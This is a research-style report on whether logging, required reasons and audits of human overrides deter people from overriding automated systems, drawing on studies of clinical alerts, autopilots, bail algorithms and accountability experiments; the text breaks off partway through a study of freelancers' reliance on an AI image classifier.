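# Does recording human overrides of automated systems make people less willing to override?

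## Overrides, records of overrides, and when an override is justified

An override is a person's decision to reject or change what an automated system recommends or does, or to take over from it. Hospitals, airlines, public agencies and carmakers rely on overrides as a safeguard for when the software is wrong. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) says effective human oversight means involvement with a "tangible, positive impact on outcomes", which is hard to achieve for someone who never overrules the system.

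Many of the same organisations keep records of overrides. Software may store the user's name and the time, and may require the user to enter a reason. A manager may review the monthly figures, and lawyers may request all of these records after an accident. Engineers can use the records to identify useless warnings, and a hospital can use them to find a prescriber who dismisses every warning. But a person who expects to be held accountable for rejecting the computer's advice, and never for following it, has a motive to follow it even when it looks wrong. It is hard to establish whether people behave that way, because much of the evidence doesn't separate sound overrides from careless ones.

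### What counts as an override

Much of the research is about prescribing. For example, a doctor orders a drug, and clinical decision support (software that gives clinicians alerts or recommendations about a patient) warns that the dose is high for someone with weak kidneys. If the doctor places the order anyway, that is an override, even though the doctor's decision came before the warning.

Even this simple case is easy to miscount. Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses*, studied drug alerts in a Seoul emergency department. They counted an override when the doctor either left the order unchanged or dropped it and then gave the same patient the identical prescription within 48 hours. In the stored click data, 200 of the 382 alerts sampled were classed as overridden and 182 as not. After reading the patients' charts, the team counted 355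 overrides. Doctors had therefore overridden at least 155 of the 182 alerts classed as not overridden.

A pilot who sees the autopilot climbing past the assigned altitude can push against the controls while it is still engaged, or switch it off and level the aircraft by hand. Both are overrides in the broad sense, but *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems* (2014), guidance from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, uses "override" only for opposing a function "without first disengaging" it. Pilots and autopilots working against each other are a hazard. According to EASA (2006), the European aviation safety agency, conflicting actions by the two contributed to a 1994 accident at Nagoya, Japan.

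When an automated system that steers a car and holds its speed fails to slow for a stopped lorry, the driver overrides it by braking. Under *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), UNECE's international rules for approving such systems, any temporary intervention through the brakes, transmission, accelerator or steering counts as an override. The rules also make the driver responsible for the vehicle the whole time.

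A failure to override is the opposite mistake. The person goes along with the system even though the available information shows that it is wrong. For example, a driver doesn't brake, or a doctor cuts a dose the patient needed because of an inappropriate alert. Park and colleagues found 8 cases among their 382 in which the alert was inappropriate and the doctor wrongly followed it. Such cases are hard to find because they look like ordinary agreement on the screen.

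### When an override is justified

An override is justified if it was right given the information available at the time, regardless of the outcome. Researchers often use a simpler test, which is whether the system's advice proved correct. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how studies measure people's reliance on AI, defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice.

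*In Search of Verifiability* (2023) calls this "outcome-graded" reliance and raises a good objection to it. Two loan applications might have identical details and the same AI prediction, yet one borrower repays and the other defaults. On the outcome-graded test, following the AI was appropriate in one case and inappropriate in the other, though nobody could have told the two apart. The paper proposes "strategy-graded" reliance instead, which means following the AI when one can expect it to do better than oneself, and rejecting it otherwise. For example, a camera's automatic exposure is usually accurate but errs in snow, so an experienced photographer has good reason to override it on a snowy slope before seeing the picture.

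In an invented case, a doctor wants to continue a pair of drugs that sets off an interaction alert. The patient has taken both for two years without trouble, recent blood tests are normal, and the alternatives have failed. The doctor overrides the alert and arranges monitoring. A week later the patient has a rare bleed. Under the definition, the override was justified and the bleed doesn't change that, though investigators who start from the bleed and work backwards may find this hard to accept.

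Another doctor clicks past a penicillin allergy alert without reading it. The chart lists a severe reaction in childhood. The entry turns out to belong to a different patient, and the drug does no harm. The override was still unjustified, because all the information available at the time supported accepting the alert.

Suppose a doctor dismisses every alert unread, and in one case the chart happens to support the order. That override counts as justified, because the definition requires only that the available information support the decision, not that the doctor use it. The habit is still dangerous, and a reviewer who has only the chart usually can't detect it.

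Experts also don't always agree on which overrides were justified. Park and colleagues had a physician, a pharmacist and a nurse judge the doctors' responses from the charts. Their agreement was 0.28, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviews 23 studies and reports much higher agreement, between 0.79 and 0.97. Reviewers in those studies generally checked the doctor's stated reason against the chart and published guidelines, whereas the Seoul system collected no reasons.

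### Five things that "recording" can mean

An override log records that a person overrode the system, without requiring an extra step from that person. The Seoul hospital had one. Its alerts appeared as text beside the order and needed no response, and the researchers later drew the orders and alerts from the hospital's data warehouse. Usually only analysts and software teams read such a log, if anyone does. It is more likely to lead to a change in the alert than to any consequence for the doctor. A log alone doesn't include the doctor's reasoning, so Park and colleagues could not judge 6 of their cases.

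A required-reason rule makes anyone who overrides enter an explanation. Typing it or picking it from a menu takes a few seconds, and it leaves a signed statement on file that colleagues, or a reviewer months later, can compare with what happened next. In the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, common entries were "will monitor" and "patients have tolerated before", and some prescribers chose "other" and left the box empty. A recorded reason can also help the person who gave it, because whether an override was justified depends on what was known at the time, and a note written then is about the best evidence of that.

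A person can get past a hard stop only by getting someone else's approval or taking a further step outside the screen, such as telephoning the pharmacy. The pharmacist who takes the call learns of the override before it happens and can refuse it. Even a successful request takes time. Hard stops are therefore ambiguous evidence about the effect of recording. If overrides fall after a hospital introduces one, some prescribers may have disliked explaining themselves, while others may have been unable to get past the stop.

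An override audit is a later review of overrides or override rates by a supervisor, employer or regulator. It may lead to better alert rules, or to a conversation with the manager, retraining or a target. Override rates are easy to compute and to link to named people. *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, a study of alerts about drugs and kidney function, separated the 25 most frequent overriders, who overrode 95.0% of alerts, from the remaining overriders, who overrode 78.9%. The researchers wanted to understand prescribing, but a manager could use the same data to rank individual physicians.

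Finally, someone may use the record in discipline or in court. Managers, licensing boards, opposing lawyers and judges then read it, and the consequences range from a warning to dismissal, loss of a licence or damages. They usually read it after something has gone wrong, so they know the outcome, which the operator did not know when deciding whether to override.

The five overlap in practice. A single click can be logged, reviewed in an audit and used as evidence in court, and the person clicking may not know which of these will happen. Two further features can apply to any of the five. Unequal recording makes overriding more visible or more laborious than accepting, for instance when rejecting an alert requires a written reason and accepting it takes one click. A protected record is one that an organisation may use for learning but, within stated limits, not for punishment.

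### Automation bias

People fail to override automated systems even when they have no reason to fear a record. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid, or to miss what it misses, instead of checking other information. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka distinguishes two kinds of error. In an error of omission, a person overlooks a problem because the aid did not flag it. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong directive without checking it, or despite other information that contradicts it.

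Skitka tested 80 students on a simplified flight task in which they tracked a moving target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. The experimenters told this half that the aid could fail but that the gauges and other instruments were always accurate. The aid gave no prompt for six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On six other events, the aid gave a directive that the instruments contradicted, and students followed an average of 3.92 of these directives. Only one student made none of these errors.

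We can tell which overrides would have been justified because the experimenters planted the errors and the correct reading was on the screen. Blind faith in the aid does not explain the result very well, since the students thought its directives were right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. The aid helped overall. Students who had it handled 88.67 of the 100 events correctly on average, compared with 83.68 for those who did not.

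Automation bias persists with newer software. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites evidence of it in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, and notes that its size seems to vary with the task, the interface and accountability. The bias may get worse as systems improve. UNECE warns in its driving rules that drivers will trust a better system more and supervise it less.

Automation bias makes deterrence harder to detect. When a nurse accepts a wrong recommendation, the database entry is the same whether the nurse missed the error or noticed it but was deterred by having to explain an override.

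### Why a lower override rate does not settle the question

The natural way to look for deterrence is to compare override rates before and after recording begins, but these rates combine overrides of wrong advice with overrides of correct advice. People often cannot judge whether advice is correct, as Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues observe in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, so they accept some wrong advice and override some correct advice.

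The same override rate can produce very different results. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues (2022) consider an AI that is right two-thirds of the time and people who follow it two-thirds of the time. The final decisions could be anywhere from 33.3% to 100% correct. Their experiment used 12 loan applications, with right advice on 8 and wrong advice on 4. A participant who overrode the AI four times would get all 12 decisions right if every override was of wrong advice, but only 4 right if every override was of right advice.

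Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong. For simplicity, an override counts as justified whenever the recommendation is wrong, which assumes that a person who looked could have seen each error. The example also assumes that overriding a wrong recommendation corrects the error. Before recording begins, people override 40 of the 50 wrong recommendations and 60 of the 950 right ones. After it begins, the total number of overrides halves, from 100 to 50. The table shows two of the many ways this could happen.

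| | Before recording | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All overrides | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Justified overrides | 40 | 38 | 20 |
| Unjustified overrides | 60 | 12 | 30 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 10 | 12 | 30 |
| Justified share of all overrides | 40% | 76% | 40% |
| Correct final decisions | 930 | 976 | 940 |

Case A is an improvement because people have given up most of their needless overrides and still catch nearly all the errors they caught before. Case B is the harm that critics of recording fear, because people have dropped half of both their needless and their justified overrides, and accepted errors have tripled. A manager who sees only that the override rate fell from 10% to 5% cannot tell which case occurred.

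Checking the quality of the overrides does not solve this. The justified share in case B is still 40%, so an auditor who graded a sample of overrides without error would report no change. The damage is among the accepted recommendations, which the auditor would not review. Hospital research often has the same gap. In the kidney-alert study, prescribers overrode 78.2% of alerts, and reviewers judged 85 of 289 sampled overrides (29.4%) appropriate. Because the sample contained only overrides, it cannot show how many alerts the prescribers wrongly followed. The appropriate share was also far lower than in Seoul, where 340 of the 355 overrides were justifiable, so a high override rate reveals little about the quality of the overrides.

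*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, treats monitoring an AI system as a signal detection task, in which an observer must distinguish real signs of trouble from everything else. Two rates describe how well the observer does this: the share of errors caught and the share of sound recommendations needlessly rejected. In case A, the catch rate falls from 80% to 76%, while needless rejections fall from 6.3% to 1.3%. In case B, the catch rate falls to 40%, and needless rejections fall only to 3.2%.

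The bottom row of the table can also mislead, because the number of correct decisions can rise while people get worse at catching the system's mistakes. Case B produces ten more correct decisions than before because the system is usually right and people now agree with it more often. Something similar happened in an experiment that didn't involve recording. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with an AI that was right on 75% of the cars. Some participants saw only its combined verdict, and others also saw its separate assessments of the photographs and the specifications. Those who saw the separate assessments followed correct advice more often (74.7% of the time, compared with 69.8%) and overrode wrong advice less often (35.8%, compared with 41.9%). Their overall accuracy was 2.2 percentage points higher, a difference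 too small for the experiment to confirm.

The value of such a trade depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Case B has 30 fewer needless overrides than before recording and 20 more accepted errors, so ten more decisions are correct. But if an accepted error does more than one and a half times the harm of a needless override, case B is worse overall.

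## Why a record might deter people, and what the argument assumes

A record could deter a justified override. Suppose a bank's software recommends refusing a loan. The loan officer has met the applicant, has seen proof that the missed payments on file date from a long hospital stay, and thinks the loan is sound. If she approves it, the system will store her name beside the override, and her manager will find it there if the borrower defaults. She refuses the loan, since nobody will then learn that the applicant would have repaid.

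The argument that this happens outside invented banks has five premises:

1. People know that the record exists.
2. The record exposes overriding more than accepting.
3. A wrong override therefore costs the person more than wrongly following the system.
4. People respond by overriding less.
5. Some of the overrides lost in this way were justified.

### A model of the choice

A person thinks the system is wrong with probability p. Overriding takes effort c, whether or not the override turns out to be right. A wrong override brings blame b_o, and wrongly following the system brings blame b_f. Overriding then has an expected cost of c + (1 − p) × b_o, because the override is wrong if the system was right. Following has an expected cost of p × b_f. Overriding is the cheaper choice when

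p > (b_o + c) / (b_o + b_f)

Both kinds of blame already include the chance of discovery. If the loan officer's penalty for a wrong override is 100 and there is a one in ten chance that anyone notices it, b_o is 10. A record that doubles that chance raises b_o to 20 without changing the penalty.

People also care about getting the decision right. If this concern has the same weight H for both mistakes, the threshold becomes (H + b_o + c) / (2H + b_o + b_f).

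| Arrangement | H | b_o | b_f | c | Person overrides when p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No record | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Record exposes wrong overrides and takes effort | 0 | 20 | 10 | 1 | 0.70 |
| Record exposes both mistakes and takes effort | 0 | 20 | 20 | 1 | 0.525 |
| Record exposes only wrong following | 0 | 10 | 20 | 0 | 0.33 |
| As in the second row, but the person cares about the outcome | 100 | 20 | 10 | 1 | 0.53 |

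In the second row, the person gives up every override with p between 0.50 and 0.70. If wrongly overriding and wrongly following the system do equal harm, and p fairly reflects the evidence, those overrides were justified because the system was more likely wrong than right. Most of the loss comes from blame, since doubling b_o alone would put the threshold at 0.67, while the effort alone would put it at 0.55. The deterrent nearly disappears when the record exposes both mistakes equally, and people override more than they did with no record when it exposes only wrong following.

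When a person cares about the outcome, the range of lost overrides shrinks from 20 percentage points to less than three. The model therefore predicts that a record will deter a clerk who processes strangers' files more than a pilot who is aboard the aircraft.

A manager who simply wants a low override rate discourages right and wrong overrides alike, so that pressure belongs in c. If both kinds of blame are set at 10 and the person doesn't care about the outcome, raising c to 5 lifts the threshold to 0.75. Once c reaches 10, the person never overrides, however obvious the error.

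Some overrides are justified even when p is well below 0.50. If an accepted error does 100 units of harm and a needless override does 25, the right policy is to override whenever p exceeds 0.20. For a person who cares about those harms but also faces blame of 10 for each mistake, the threshold rises to 0.24. If a record raises b_o to 20 and c to 1, the same person's threshold rises to 0.30.

McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, analyse a closely related model. A judge chooses between a safe action, jailing a defendant, and a risky one, release. A judge who goes against the algorithm's recommendation and is wrong suffers an extra loss, which they attribute to audits and backlash or to loss aversion. If jailing someone needlessly and releasing someone who offends each carry a loss of 10, the judge should release whenever the chance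 of an offence is at most one half. An extra loss of 10 for releasing wrongly against advice lowers that limit to one third, so the judge overrides a recommendation to jail only if it is at least two-thirds likely to be wrong, which matches the 0.67 above.

McLaughlin and Spiess prove that a larger extra loss makes people follow recommendations more, and that their decisions get worse or at best stay the same. The harm comes from people not using what they know, such as what a judge learned from the defendant's answers in court. It tends to be greatest in uncertain cases, while a judge who is sure of the answer behaves as before. In some settings, people would decide better with no recommendation. These results apply to people who have such preferences, and don't show whether real people have them.

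### Who knows about the record, and what it exposes

Many people may not know that a record exists, or may never think about it. A silent log like the one in the Seoul emergency department can't deter a doctor who is unaware of it. A required reason is much harder to overlook because the person has to give one at every override. Deterrence depends on what people believe, so a log that nobody reads may still deter them. A study of deterrence therefore needs to measure what its subjects thought would happen to the record.

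The objection to the second premise is that computers usually store acceptances too. If the loan system logs every decision with a name and a time, an investigator can trace a bad approval to the officer whether or not the software recommended it. The imbalance must then have another source, which may be a screen that requires a written reason only for overrides, or reviewers who search the log for overrides and don't check acceptances.

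Blame can also be uneven because some mistakes never come to light. McLaughlin and Spiess point out that a judge who jails a low-risk defendant may escape scrutiny, since nobody sees how the defendant would have behaved outside. Similarly, when the software recommends refusing a loan, nobody sees the mistake if the loan officer wrongly follows it. b_f is therefore close to zero, and if she cares only about blame, she will never override. When the software recommends approval, the mistake nobody sees is wrongly overriding it. With b_o at zero, b_f at 10 and c at 1, she would override if she thought the chance that the software was wrong was just over one in ten. The same log can therefore discourage overrides of refusals and encourage overrides of approvals, and a study that pools the two could find no effect.

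### Who gets the blame

The best-known idea about blame and automation only partly supports the third premise. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that when an automated system fails, blame tends to fall on the nearest human operator, even one who had little control over what happened. Elish compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

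One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off emergency pumps that had started automatically. That override made the accident much worse, but the control room had no direct gauge of the water level, and the indirect reading was false. The operators may have been justified given the information they had. Even so, the presidential commission wrote that the accident would have been a minor incident "except for human failures".

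In other cases people blamed the operator for going along with the machine. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, after its software misidentified her. The car's own safety features would probably have stopped it in time, but they were off while Uber's software was driving. Within days the local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault and charges against the safety driver were possible. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) describes a similar episode in Detroit, where police arrested a man because of a clearly incorrect facial recognition match. The companies behind the system blamed its human users. Detroit's police chief blamed a "horrible investigation", and the detective and the commanding officer faced discipline.

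Elish makes a good case that operators take blame that belongs to designers and managers, an effect she calls the "moral crumple zone". The third premise also requires this blame to be heavier for operators who override. But the operator is the person closest to the failure whether they overrode the machine or obeyed it, so they could be blamed either way. If the moral crumple zone raises both kinds of blame equally, the model gives a threshold of about 0.525 and very little deterrence. If operators mostly hear about colleagues who got into trouble for trusting the machine, they should override more.

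It is also unclear how often blame falls on operators, and a few famous accidents can't show this. Elish herself gives the counterexample of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The press blamed the computer, and lawsuits targeted the manufacturer. Elish says that moral crumple zones are not a feature of every automated system and that the argument concerns public perceptions of blame, not legal liability. *I Need Your Advice... Human Perceptions of Robot Moral Advising Behaviors* (2021) reports an experiment on moral advice in which participants blamed robot advisors more than human ones. This shows that people will blame a machine, but it doesn't show that they blame the person it advised any less.

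Some anecdotes fit the third premise better. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) mentions a Milwaukee district attorney who faced calls for removal over low bail for a man who went on to kill. Part of the complaint was that the bail did not match the defendant's risk assessment.

Experiments with the general public give the premise less support. American adults read about a judge who gave probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then killed a pedestrian. In some versions an algorithm had recommended probation, and in others it had recommended jail. Readers did not blame the judge significantly more for rejecting the algorithm's advice than for taking it, and they blamed a judge who took the advice no less than one who decided alone. Readers with more trust in experts did blame the judge more for rejecting the advice. A hospital board or an employer that chose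 the software might react like those readers, but the experiments did not test that.

How responsible people feel also matters, since they may expect others to judge them as they judge themselves. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people oversaw a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. An AI system left them six, four, two or one selectable actions, and the last emergency always ended in a crash. Participants felt less responsible for a crash only when they had a single action to select, and those with two options felt as responsible as those with six. People may therefore see following the computer as a weaker excuse than the third premise requires. But the study measured feelings of responsibility, not blame from others, and did not compare justified overrides with unjustified ones.

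The strongest objection is that reviewers may excuse a justified override that turns out wrong, whereas in the model they blame the person who made it. At p = 0.60, overriding is reasonable when the two mistakes are equally harmful, yet it will be a mistake four times in ten. If reviewers excused every override that was justified when it was made, the loan officer could approve the loan without fear of blame, and a note of her reasons would protect her. The third premise therefore requires that reviewers judge by results, or that people expect them to. McLaughlin and Spiess think that judging by results is a real danger even where the rules forbid it, because an evaluator who knows the outcome may find it hard to ignore.

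### Whether people respond

Kentucky's bail judges provide some of the best field evidence that incentives of this kind change decisions. Before June 2011, court staff could tell a judge whether a defendant's predicted risk of rearrest or a missed court date was low, moderate or high. A new law then recommended release without money bail for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants, while the risk calculation stayed the same. In a dataset of about 131,000 cases, Albright compared these defendants with high-risk ones, for whom the law made no recommendation.

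Lenient decisions rose by about 50% in low- and moderate-risk cases. The law had also required judges to discuss the risk level, so part of the rise could have come from judges who had previously ignored it. Albright estimated that judges were already using the levels in about 80% of cases, and concluded that the recommendation itself raised lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases.

Because most judges already had the prediction, Albright infers that the recommendation made some mistakes less damaging to them, by giving them what an earlier version of the paper calls "reputational cover". In the model, this lowers b_f. Halving b_f from 10 to 5 raises the threshold to 0.67, as doubling b_o does, so a recommendation can deter overrides even if nobody punishes them more.

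Other possible explanations are that judges deferred to the legislature or took the recommendation as a sign of what their colleagues would do. The law also required judges to give a reason for departing from the recommendation, although a few words on the phone, such as "flight risk", were enough. The study does not isolate the effect of that requirement. The share of lenient decisions also does not show whether the harsher decisions that judges gave up would have been justified.

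Elections offer a way to test the effect of scrutiny itself. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* reports that judges up for re-election were much more likely to follow an algorithm's recommendation to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, and that their release decisions returned to normal soon afterwards. This seems to support the fourth premise, but voters may simply punish leniency, whatever the algorithm recommends. A better test would be whether judges also become more willing to follow recommendations to release. Pretrial misconduct hardly changed, so following the algorithm more often brought little visible benefit, but the overall figure is not enough to tell which of the lost overrides were justified.

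The main objection to the fourth premise is that overriding less is only one way to avoid blame. The loan officer could check the hospital letter again, ask a colleague, or write a fuller note, and then override with more confidence. That would produce fewer but better overrides. Some organisations require a written justification and a supervisor's approval for overrides, and Green lists this as a practice that researchers still need to evaluate.

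### Whether the lost overrides were worth having

The fifth premise is almost certainly true, because it requires only that some of the lost overrides were justified. The serious objection is that there may be too few justified overrides to matter. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* that 90% of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of those judges' overrides were no better than random. Green surveyed the wider research and similarly concluded that people usually override algorithms in harmful ways. A record that made such judges override less would improve their decisions on average.

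The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* reports suggestive evidence that these judges made more use of relevant private information and were less likely to overreact to highly salient events. These are the overrides a court would want to keep. The study can identify judges who override well on average, which most research on overrides can't do, but it doesn't establish which individual overrides were justified given the information available.

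In the model, recording overrides first deters the ones people are least sure about. These will mostly be bad overrides if the people with good judgment are also the confident ones. But if people with poor judgment are overconfident and those with good judgment are aware of their doubts, recording will deter good overrides instead. The model doesn't establish which of these is true.

Bail is also an unusually hard case for human judgement, because the judge has to predict behaviour better than an algorithm does. A driver who can see a stopped lorry ahead has much better evidence that the system is wrong. With p close to 1, the driver would override even at a threshold of 0.70. If the model is roughly right, a record is most likely to deter doubtful overrides, where experts might disagree afterwards about whether the person was justified.

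### What the model leaves out

The model treats effort as fixed, but ten seconds of typing is a much greater burden when three patients are waiting than in a quiet office. A driver with one second to brake isn't weighing up blame at all. People can also avoid the record without following the system, as some of the Seoul doctors did by cancelling an order and entering it again.

Trust enters the model only through p, which is taken as given. In practice, trust changes with experience. A person who rarely learns how overrides turned out may keep trusting the system too much or too little. Reviewing the record and telling that person the results could correct this over time.

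The model's largest omission is attention. It applies to a person who has already formed a view about whether the system is wrong. Many of Skitka's students overlooked the error, and a record can't deter people from an override they never considered. People who expect to answer for a decision may also check more before making it, and could then catch errors they would otherwise have missed. Psychologists have tested this in the laboratory by making people accountable for their performance.

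## Experiments on accountability and people's checking of automation

Psychologists call people accountable when they expect to have to explain or justify their conduct to someone else. *Accountability and Automation Bias*, by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (2000), reports the best-known test of whether accountability changes how people use automation. Students did the simplified flight task from Skitka's NASA research, in which an automated aid misses some events and gives some directives that the instruments contradict. Students who had to answer for either their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation-bias errors than students who did not have to answer for anything. Having to answer for something narrower, such as how well they tracked the target or how fast they responded, did not reduce these errors. This makes sense, since a student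 judged on speed has a good reason to press the button the aid names without checking the gauge.

The researchers deliberately made some of the aid's directives wrong, so fewer errors of commission mean more justified overrides. But the error count does not show whether accountable students also rejected more of the aid's correct directives.

The finding is still repeated as practical advice. RAND's *Your New Teammate Is a Machine. Are You Ready?* (2025), a commentary on working with AI, states that accountability for performance or accuracy reduced automation bias, whereas greater proficiency with AI does not reliably do so. An organisation that logs overrides could easily cite the experiment in its defence. However, the students were accountable for their accuracy whether they followed the aid or rejected it, not for their overrides in particular. In the terms of the threshold model, both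 kinds of blame rose together.

### Why answering for accuracy might help

One explanation is that people treat the aid as a colleague who has taken over part of the job. In her NASA report, Skitka asked students whether the aid had allowed them to "off-load responsibility" for the gauges and the map. Those who agreed more strongly made more errors of omission (a correlation of 0.44) and commission (0.66). Expecting to answer for the result could counter this by making students feel responsible for the whole job again.

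Telling people to check did much less. In another of Skitka's experiments, 144 students did the same flight task, 48 alone and the rest in pairs. Some were told that they could verify the aid's directives, and others that they must. A third group was taught about the two kinds of automation error and how to avoid them. Half the crews also saw the word "Verify" beside every directive. The students taught about the errors followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong directives, compared with 3.84 for those told they could verify. Those told they must verify followed 3.31, which was not reliably better than 3.84. Neither the on-screen prompt nor a second crew member made a difference. None of these measures reduced errors of omission.

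The second crew member's failure to help is the more surprising result, because two people should notice more than one person does. Skitka points to earlier research on social loafing, the tendency to make less effort in a group. In one study, people in groups of three made more than twice as many errors in spotting brief flashes on a screen as people working alone. A student with a co-pilot shares the responsibility, whereas a student who will be interviewed about their own accuracy still bears it alone.

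Accountability also helped in an experiment with a much less reliable aid. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* had 52 students identify targets in a simulated combat task, using an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the worse aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among those who were accountable. Accountability may have made them stop following the faulty aid's advice. However, the error count combined cases where students accepted wrong advice with cases where they rejected right advice.

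### Professional pilots

Mosier, Skitka and their colleagues also used a simulator to test professional pilots who flew modern aircraft with electronic displays. The scenarios gave the pilots opportunities to make the same two kinds of error. Making pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. The researchers then looked at how the pilots described themselves, and found that those who said they felt accountable for their performance and for how they worked with the automation were more likely to double-check it against other cues and less likely to make errors.

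This second result is a correlation. Although the researchers could decide which pilots to hold accountable, they could not control who felt accountable. Conscientiousness may lead pilots both to feel accountable and to check the instruments, without the feeling causing the checking. Having just checked everything carefully could also have made pilots readier to describe themselves as accountable. An earlier report by Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (1996), has the same weakness. It drew on two groups of people and based its conclusion on those who perceived themselves as accountable.

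A simulator study of this kind can easily miss a modest effect, so its failure to find one does not prove that imposed accountability does nothing for professionals. The effect is also plausibly smaller for airline pilots than for students in a psychology laboratory. Pilots already answer to their employer, the regulator and their passengers, so an experimenter's request adds little, while the students start with almost nothing at stake.

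When the pilots in the simulator described how they had made their decisions, they were likely to "remember" cues that had not been there but that they would have expected to see. A recorded explanation can therefore be sincere but wrong about what the person saw. This is a reason to record the instrument readings or the patient's results at the time, along with the person's account.

### What people answer for, and to whom

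The standard review of this research, by Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock (1999), examines why accountability sometimes improves judgement and sometimes makes it worse. They distinguish process accountability, in which people answer for how they decided, from outcome accountability, in which people answer for how things turned out. Under process accountability, a doctor who dismissed an alert would be asked which results she looked at first and whether she considered another drug. Under outcome accountability, she would be asked whether the patient bled. Lerner and Tetlock conclude that process accountability is more likely to produce careful, self-critical thought. Under outcome accountability, people can be blamed for bad luck, so they may choose what is easiest to defend instead of what is best.

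The advantage of process accountability may not always hold. In *Hour of Judgment*, a dissertation on judgement under accountability, Sluga treats it as an open question whether scrutinising the process leads to more accurate judgements than scrutinising only the outcome.

The effect of accountability also depends on whether people know their audience's opinion. In one of Tetlock's experiments from 1983, people who expected to justify their position either thought about the issue in a more complex way or shifted their views. Lerner and Tetlock's explanation is that people who know the audience's opinion can save themselves trouble by moving towards it, while people who don't know it have to anticipate objections from several sides. Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, summarises the review as finding that accountability helps most when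 people learn of it before they decide and the audience is unknown. People who learn of it afterwards tend to defend what they have already done.

Even careful thought can make decisions worse. Lerner and Tetlock report that accountability reduces some biases and amplifies others. For example, accountable people may give weight to irrelevant details because they want to take account of everything. A loan officer who does this might check the applicant's file more thoroughly and then reject sound advice because of an irrelevant detail in the file.

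An override log by itself leaves out the person's reasoning, so for someone who knows the log exists, it is closer to outcome accountability than to process accountability. If the employer hasn't said what the log is for, people can only guess how a reader would judge them. Once managers announce a target for fewer overrides, people know that they are expected to override less, and Tetlock's work suggests that they will drift towards doing so.

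Requiring a reason for an override looks more like process accountability, because people must explain their decision. But they are usually asked after they have chosen to override, when people are inclined to defend a decision instead of reconsidering it. The rule could still affect the decision if people expect to be asked and think about their reason beforehand. People who accept the advice don't have to explain anything, so the rule gives them no comparable incentive to check it first.

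Wilkins tested a form of accountability slightly closer to recording. Forty people played a resource-sharing game with an automated partner. Wilkins told half of them that an interview would follow and the other half that no data were being collected, and no authority figure was present. The two groups differed significantly in how much they shared and in the separate scores of player and partner. They did not differ significantly in combined score, workload or how prepared they felt to justify their decisions. León, Chiou and Wilkins appear to describe the same experiment in *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*. They say the accountable half expected to justify their decision strategy, which is process accountability.

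Expecting an interview changed behaviour without a supervisor in the room, but the players and their partners did not clearly do better together. The experiment can't separate the effect of being recorded from the effect of having to explain, because one half expected both and the other half expected neither. It also measured sharing, so it can't show whether anyone made more justified overrides.

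### When the record exposes reliance on the AI

In all these experiments, people answered for their work as a whole. Almog (2026), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, tested the effect of recording one specific behaviour, how often people took the AI's advice. In July 2025, Almog hired 450 freelancers in the United States through Upwork, an online labour market, to sort 50 blurred images each into 16 categories. For each image, workers chose a category before seeing the AI's recommendation. If the two differed, they could keep their answer or switch. They knew that the AI was right 85% of the time.

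Each worker received $10, and 30% would get an offer to repeat the job for $20. A human resources specialist scored the workers to help decide who would return. For one group, the specialist saw only the share of final answers that were correct. For the others, the specialist also saw how often the worker had switched to the AI's answer. All workers knew what the specialist would see and that the specialist had instructions to judge only how accurate they were likely to be on the same job with the same AI.

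The table gives the results. The figures for workers whose reliance was visible are the private group's average plus Almog's estimate of the difference, except in the last row, which gives the observed shares.

| | Reliance private | Reliance visible |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before seeing the AI's answer | 55.3% | 56.1% |
| Switched to the AI's answer when it disagreed | 64.0% | 56.0% |
| Correct after seeing the AI's answer | 79.1% | 76.4% |
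| Seconds spent on the first choice | 21.3 | 23.4 |
| Workers who were more accurate than the AI alone | 24.7% | 18.5% |

When the AI disagreed with them, workers overrode it by keeping their own answer 36% of the time if nobody could see their reliance on it. Letting the specialist see their reliance raised this to 44%.

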